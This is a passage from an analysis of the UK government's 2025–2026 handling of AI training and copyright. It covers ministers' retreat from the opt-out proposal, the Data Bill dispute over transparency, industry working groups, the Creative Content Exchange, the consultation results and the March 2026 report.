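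In 2026 Getty asked the Court of Appeal to find that Stability AI infringed its copyright in the UK, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, developers could face claims in the UK over models they trained abroad. But because Getty dropped its training claim, the appeal cannot settle whether the temporary copies exception, or any other, would protect a company that trained a commercial model in the UK.

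## Did ministers drop the opt-out, and what came of their reports and working groups?

Kyle and Bryant were also backing away from the opt-out while they were changing their account of the law. By June 2025 Kyle had said it was a mistake to call the opt-out his preferred option. But neither man, while he was at DSIT, told Parliament that the government had ruled it out.

### How the ministers retreated

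Two days after the consultation closed, LBC's *Tech Secretary will not be ‘forced’ to choose one side* (2025) quoted Kyle as saying he was "really open minded about how we move forward". He said he would not let anyone force him to choose between the creative and AI industries. But he also wanted people who felt strongly to have "the right to opt out", which was still what Option 3 proposed.

The first sign of a real change came on 5 May, in the Guardian article *Ministers reconsider changes to copyright law after backlash* (Courea and Milmo, 2025). It reported that, according to an unnamed source close to Kyle, the opt-out was now only one of several options he was considering. Two days later, the Telegraph reported that he was keenest on some kind of licensing scheme, according to Complete Music Update's *UK’s Data Bill passes without creative industries’ demands* (2025).

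In the Commons on 14 May, Alison Hume asked Bryant whether the opt-out was still the preferred approach, and he talked about the package and its conditions. Another Labour MP then read out the newspaper report and asked whether it was accurate. "I am afraid that I will repeat what I just said," Bryant replied, according to Hansard. He added that ministers were "open-minded" about the 11,500 responses, which officials were still reading. That was not a good reason to withhold a conclusion, because the government had announced a preference before it received any responses.

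Kyle went further on 22 May. He told MPs he regretted that "it appeared to some that I had taken a side" because he had indicated a preferred option. Hume asked him to confirm "once and for all" that the government had abandoned the opt-out. Kyle did not say yes. According to Parallel Parliament, he said he had believed when the consultation began that an opt-out might bring the two sides together, "but I now accept that that is not the case." This was the closest either minister came to giving up the policy. The government had chosen Option 3 because it seemed to offer something to both industries, so Kyle was conceding much of the case for it.

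On 8 June he told the BBC that he had "mistakenly said this was my preferred option" and had "sort of gone back to the drawing board", as LBC's *Minister says AI ‘does lie’ but defends Government amid copyright row* (2025) reported. He said his mistake was giving the opt-out more prominence than some creators wanted.

Newton-Rex later told the Communications and Digital Committee that when the government first admitted a possible mistake, its message was essentially "We shouldn't have said anything", not that it had picked the wrong option. This fairly describes the BBC interview but is less fair to Kyle's answer to Hume, in which Kyle accepted that the opt-out had failed to do what he hoped.

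### The clash over the Data Bill

Kyle and Bryant made most of these remarks while trying to get the Data Bill through Parliament. Peers led by Beeban Kidron kept adding a duty on AI companies to disclose what they trained on, and the government kept using its Commons majority to remove it. The bill went back and forth because both Houses normally have to agree on a bill. The law firm Foot Anstey counted nine rounds in its summary, *UK Parliament passes Data (Use and Access) Bill following parliamentary “ping-pong”* (2025).

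The ministers mainly argued that Parliament should deal with AI and copyright "in the round rather than piecemeal", as Bryant put it on 7 May, because one considered law could cover all the issues. He said MPs and peers had hardly discussed some of them, such as whether performers should have a legal right over their voice and likeness. A week later he added the question of who, if anyone, should hold copyright in work made mostly by AI.

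That was a sensible approach to a complicated subject, but it didn't show that transparency had to wait. Bryant himself told MPs that payment depended on licensing and licensing on transparency, which could equally be a reason to begin with transparency. His example of proper process was also awkward. He said that the Digital Economy Act 2010 had gone through a white paper and then both Houses, but that most of it was so controversial that the next government never implemented it.

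Kyle had more specific objections to the version that peers sent back in May. He said it contained no enforcement powers and left too much to whoever was Secretary of State, so his successors might use it in "vastly different ways". Peers probably had little choice, because the Commons has the final say over public spending. John Whittingdale pointed out that the new wording provided only that the government "may" act, so it required no expenditure. Kyle instead offered MPs his "personal commitment" to resolve the issue quickly. He left DSIT less than four months later, and his promise bound his successor even less than a discretionary power would have.

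The ministers also made concessions. At the start of May they offered an economic impact assessment of the consultation's options, and reports on transparency, licensing, technical solutions and developers' access to data, all due within 12 months of the bill becoming law. Kidron accused them of "pushing the issue into the long grass", according to CMU's *Seeking to keep copyright and AI out of the Data Bill* (2025). On 22 May Kyle added expert working groups, in which people from both industries would discuss transparency, licensing and technical standards.

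Westminster Brief recorded that Bryant improved the offer on 10 June. Ministers would publish the assessment and reports within nine months and make a progress statement to Parliament within six. They would also report on AI models trained overseas and the enforcement of any new rules. A group of MPs and peers, separate from the working groups, would serve as what Bryant called an "informal sounding board".

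Meg Hillier, who chaired the committee of select committee chairs, complained that the government had emailed that last proposal to two of them late on a Friday night, at an inbox nobody was monitoring. Bryant apologised in the Commons. Kyle (2025) also apologised, in *Letter from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, and explained that his department would run the group, which would not duplicate the committees' work.

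Caroline Dinenage called the parliamentary group "a distraction technique", according to Parallel Parliament. She reminded MPs that the previous Conservative government had brought AI companies and the creative industries together in a working group, without success. Kyle interrupted to say that the Conservatives had cancelled it. Dinenage replied that the AI companies had walked away because developers acting in bad faith were happy with things as they were.

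In May, Bryant had rejected a transparency amendment partly because it would "do nothing today" and would take months to have any effect. Dinenage's best point was that reports due in nine months were even less likely to help creators quickly. Bryant was right that no amendment could stop the copying overnight, but his own offer committed the government only to publishing its findings. The government could meet every deadline without changing anything for AI companies.

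The peers gave way on 11 June, and the bill passed without a transparency duty. Kidron had already said she would not press the issue again if the Commons rejected her last amendment. According to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), the government promised in the final debate a plan that would give copyright holders "as much protection and support as possible", but "without pre-judging any future legislation". Five days later, in *Letter from Baroness Jones to Lord Forsyth*, the DSIT minister Baroness Jones (2025) had to clarify one of her answers in that debate, because it might have suggested that the government already had a specific power to legislate on transparency later.

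Newton-Rex does not appear to have commented publicly on the impact assessment, the reports or the working groups when ministers announced them. His open letter of 30 May was about their statements on the state of the law. He gave his opinion of the assessment, reports and working groups in December.

### What the working groups did

Kyle and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, chaired the first meeting of the working groups on 16 July 2025. The UK government's *Creative and AI sectors kick-off next steps in finding solutions* named eight participants, all of them companies or industry bodies. OpenAI, Amazon and Meta represented the AI industry, and Sony Music, the Guardian and the Publishers Association were among those representing the creative industries. The groups did not yet have agreed terms of reference, and the talks were partly meant to settle them. Kyle said he wanted to "reset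 and refocus".

Seven weeks later Kyle moved to another department, and Liz Kendall took over his job and the commitments he had made. She delivered the six-month progress statement on 15 December, just before the deadline. By then, according to Kendall (2025), there were four working groups: one on licensing, one on transparency, one on technical standards and control over works, and one on other kinds of help for creative workers. Ministers had also met groups of MPs in October and peers in November. Kendall reported no agreement from any of these meetings.

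Newton-Rex had appeared before the Communications and Digital Committee two weeks earlier. He thought the government's round tables with the two industries were "basically good, as far as I can tell", but worried that most of the people advising ministers came from the AI side. One of his examples was the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which a technology investor had written.

Newton-Rex was much harsher about the two former DSIT ministers. He said Kyle had "clearly made a huge strategic error" by announcing, before the consultation had started, a preferred option that heavily favoured AI companies. He also said the nine Commons statements he had complained about were Bryant's, and that Kyle had said on podcasts that copyright law was uncertain. He was "very optimistic" about a fresh start under Kendall.

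### The Creative Content Exchange

In summer 2025 the government proposed a Creative Content Exchange, which was separate from the Data Bill. According to Pinsent Masons, the government described it as "a trusted marketplace" for buying, selling and licensing "digitised cultural and creative assets". Newton-Rex was least impressed by this plan, telling the Lords it was "a solution in search of a problem and a total waste of time".

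He reasoned that AI companies already had plenty of places to buy data. He named several private marketplaces, including Created by Humans and TollBit, and said rights holders were very willing to sell but AI companies did not want to pay. Reema Selhi of the Design and Artists Copyright Society told the committee that no AI company had been interested in paying for her organisation's bank of about 200,000 high-quality images, some of them from the Andy Warhol Foundation and available nowhere else. She thought the companies assumed they could get what they needed elsewhere for free.

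But Newton-Rex also said that AI companies pay for material they cannot find on the internet. If the exchange offered museum and archive collections that were not yet online, it might attract buyers that another marketplace for photographs or e-books would not. Few people knew what the exchange would contain when he called it a waste of time. Serena Dederding of the Copyright Licensing Agency, who testified beside him, said she had too little information about its scope and aims to comment further.

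He also suspected that the government might use the exchange as cover for a copyright exception. He could imagine it announcing in six or 12 months that AI companies could train on whatever they liked, and citing the exchange as proof that it still supported licensing. He offered no evidence that anyone was planning this. The government went ahead with the exchange, and a pilot was due to start in January 2026, according to LexisNexis' *UK to pilot Creative Content Exchange for AI training licences* (2026). The government has not introduced such an exception.

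### The consultation results

Along with Kendall's statement on 15 December, the government published the first figures from the consultation. Among the 10,110 people and organisations that used the online form, support for the four options was as follows, according to CMU's *UK government must rule out new AI copyright exception after “overwhelming” consensus* (2025):

| Option | Support |
|---|---|
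| Option 0: leave the law alone | 7% |
| Option 1: require a licence in all cases | 88% |
| Option 2: broad exception without an opt-out | 0.5% |
| Option 3: exception with an opt-out, then the preferred option | 3% |

Another 1,410 responses came by email. The government gave no percentages for these but said they generally showed the same sentiments.

Newton-Rex told CMU that the message "could not be clearer" and that the government "should listen to the people and rule out an AI copyright exception immediately". The government had already pointed out that the figures partly reflected how many individual creators and creative businesses had taken part. Most technology companies that responded wanted an exception of some kind. The government later added that many responses repeated or built on templates that campaigners had circulated.

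These are good reasons not to treat the 88% as a measure of public opinion. People chose whether to respond, and those whose work was at stake had the most reason to do so. The 3% is harder to dismiss, because the opt-out was meant as a compromise and hardly anyone on either side defended it. Creators thought it would take away their control, and some AI developers and researchers thought it would be stricter than other countries' rules and so would not make Britain competitive.

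Newton-Rex wanted the government to rule out an exception altogether because, he had told the Lords, the prospect of one discouraged licensing. Australia had recently ruled out an exception, and Selhi said this had encouraged licensing there, although she called her evidence anecdotal.

### The March 2026 decision and its aftermath

In January 2026 Kendall told the Communications and Digital Committee that the government had "heard loud and clear" why its opt-out proposal "has been rejected", according to Pinsent Masons. She was referring to its rejection by respondents. The government gave its own position on 18 March, the last day the new Act allowed, when it published its report and its *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment*. Kendall told MPs, "We have listened," and said the government "no longer has a preferred option", according to Press Gazette's *UK government backs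 down on plan to water down copyright*.

The withdrawal was now official, ten months after Kyle's source had told the Guardian much the same thing, but the government still did not rule out an exception. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026) reported that the government had formally rejected Option 2 but had only stopped preferring Option 3, and that it would also consider narrower exceptions for purposes such as research. The government promised not to change copyright law until it was confident that reform would meet its objectives.

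Some of the UK Government's reasons undercut ministers' 2024 argument that reform would bring AI training to Britain. The government now said it was uncertain how much investment in AI development a change in copyright law would attract, and how much the country would gain from it. It expected most training to take place wherever the rules were most permissive. After a year of consulting the public and convening talks between the two industries, it also found no consensus on how to meet its objectives.

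Peers had fought for transparency in the Data Bill. The government proposed to develop best practice on transparency with industry and keep monitoring other countries' approaches. It left open whether it would legislate, and it decided not to intervene in the licensing market for now.

Newton-Rex responded, in comments quoted by Computer Weekly, that the government was "simply declining to make a decision" and that every day of delay set the UK back. He said the market for training data could reach its full potential only if the government committed to existing copyright law. Antony Walker of the technology trade body techUK also wanted the matter settled, but he hoped for a framework that would help AI companies.

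Newton-Rex was right that this was a delay, but it was a better outcome for him than his statement implied. The law he had been defending stayed in force, and the government no longer backed Option 3. The government also said the licensing market had kept growing during the year of indecision, though it admitted that it had little public information about the deals. Nobody can say how much faster the market would have grown if ministers had ruled out an exception.

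Newton-Rex set out other worries on X, and Stephens (2026), a writer on copyright, summarised them in a blog post, *Copyright and AI Training*. He noticed that ministers were talking about compensation for rights holders but not about permission, so a future scheme might pay creators without letting them refuse. The government had also tied its transparency measures to Option 3, so dropping its preference for that option put those measures in doubt.

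The second worry has proved reasonable so far. Phelan called for a legal duty to disclose training material in a petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*. The government replied on 27 August 2026 that it was still considering what role transparency could play, and that its review of how creators can control their work online would help it decide whether such a duty was appropriate.

After the government reorganised its departments, Dinenage wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for the creative industries, on 13 October to ask which minister and department were now responsible for AI and copyright. She asked when the government would publish its review of creator control, and when it would open the consultation on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance) that it had planned for the summer. She also asked about its progress in setting up a taskforce on labelling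 AI-generated content, whose interim report was due that autumn.
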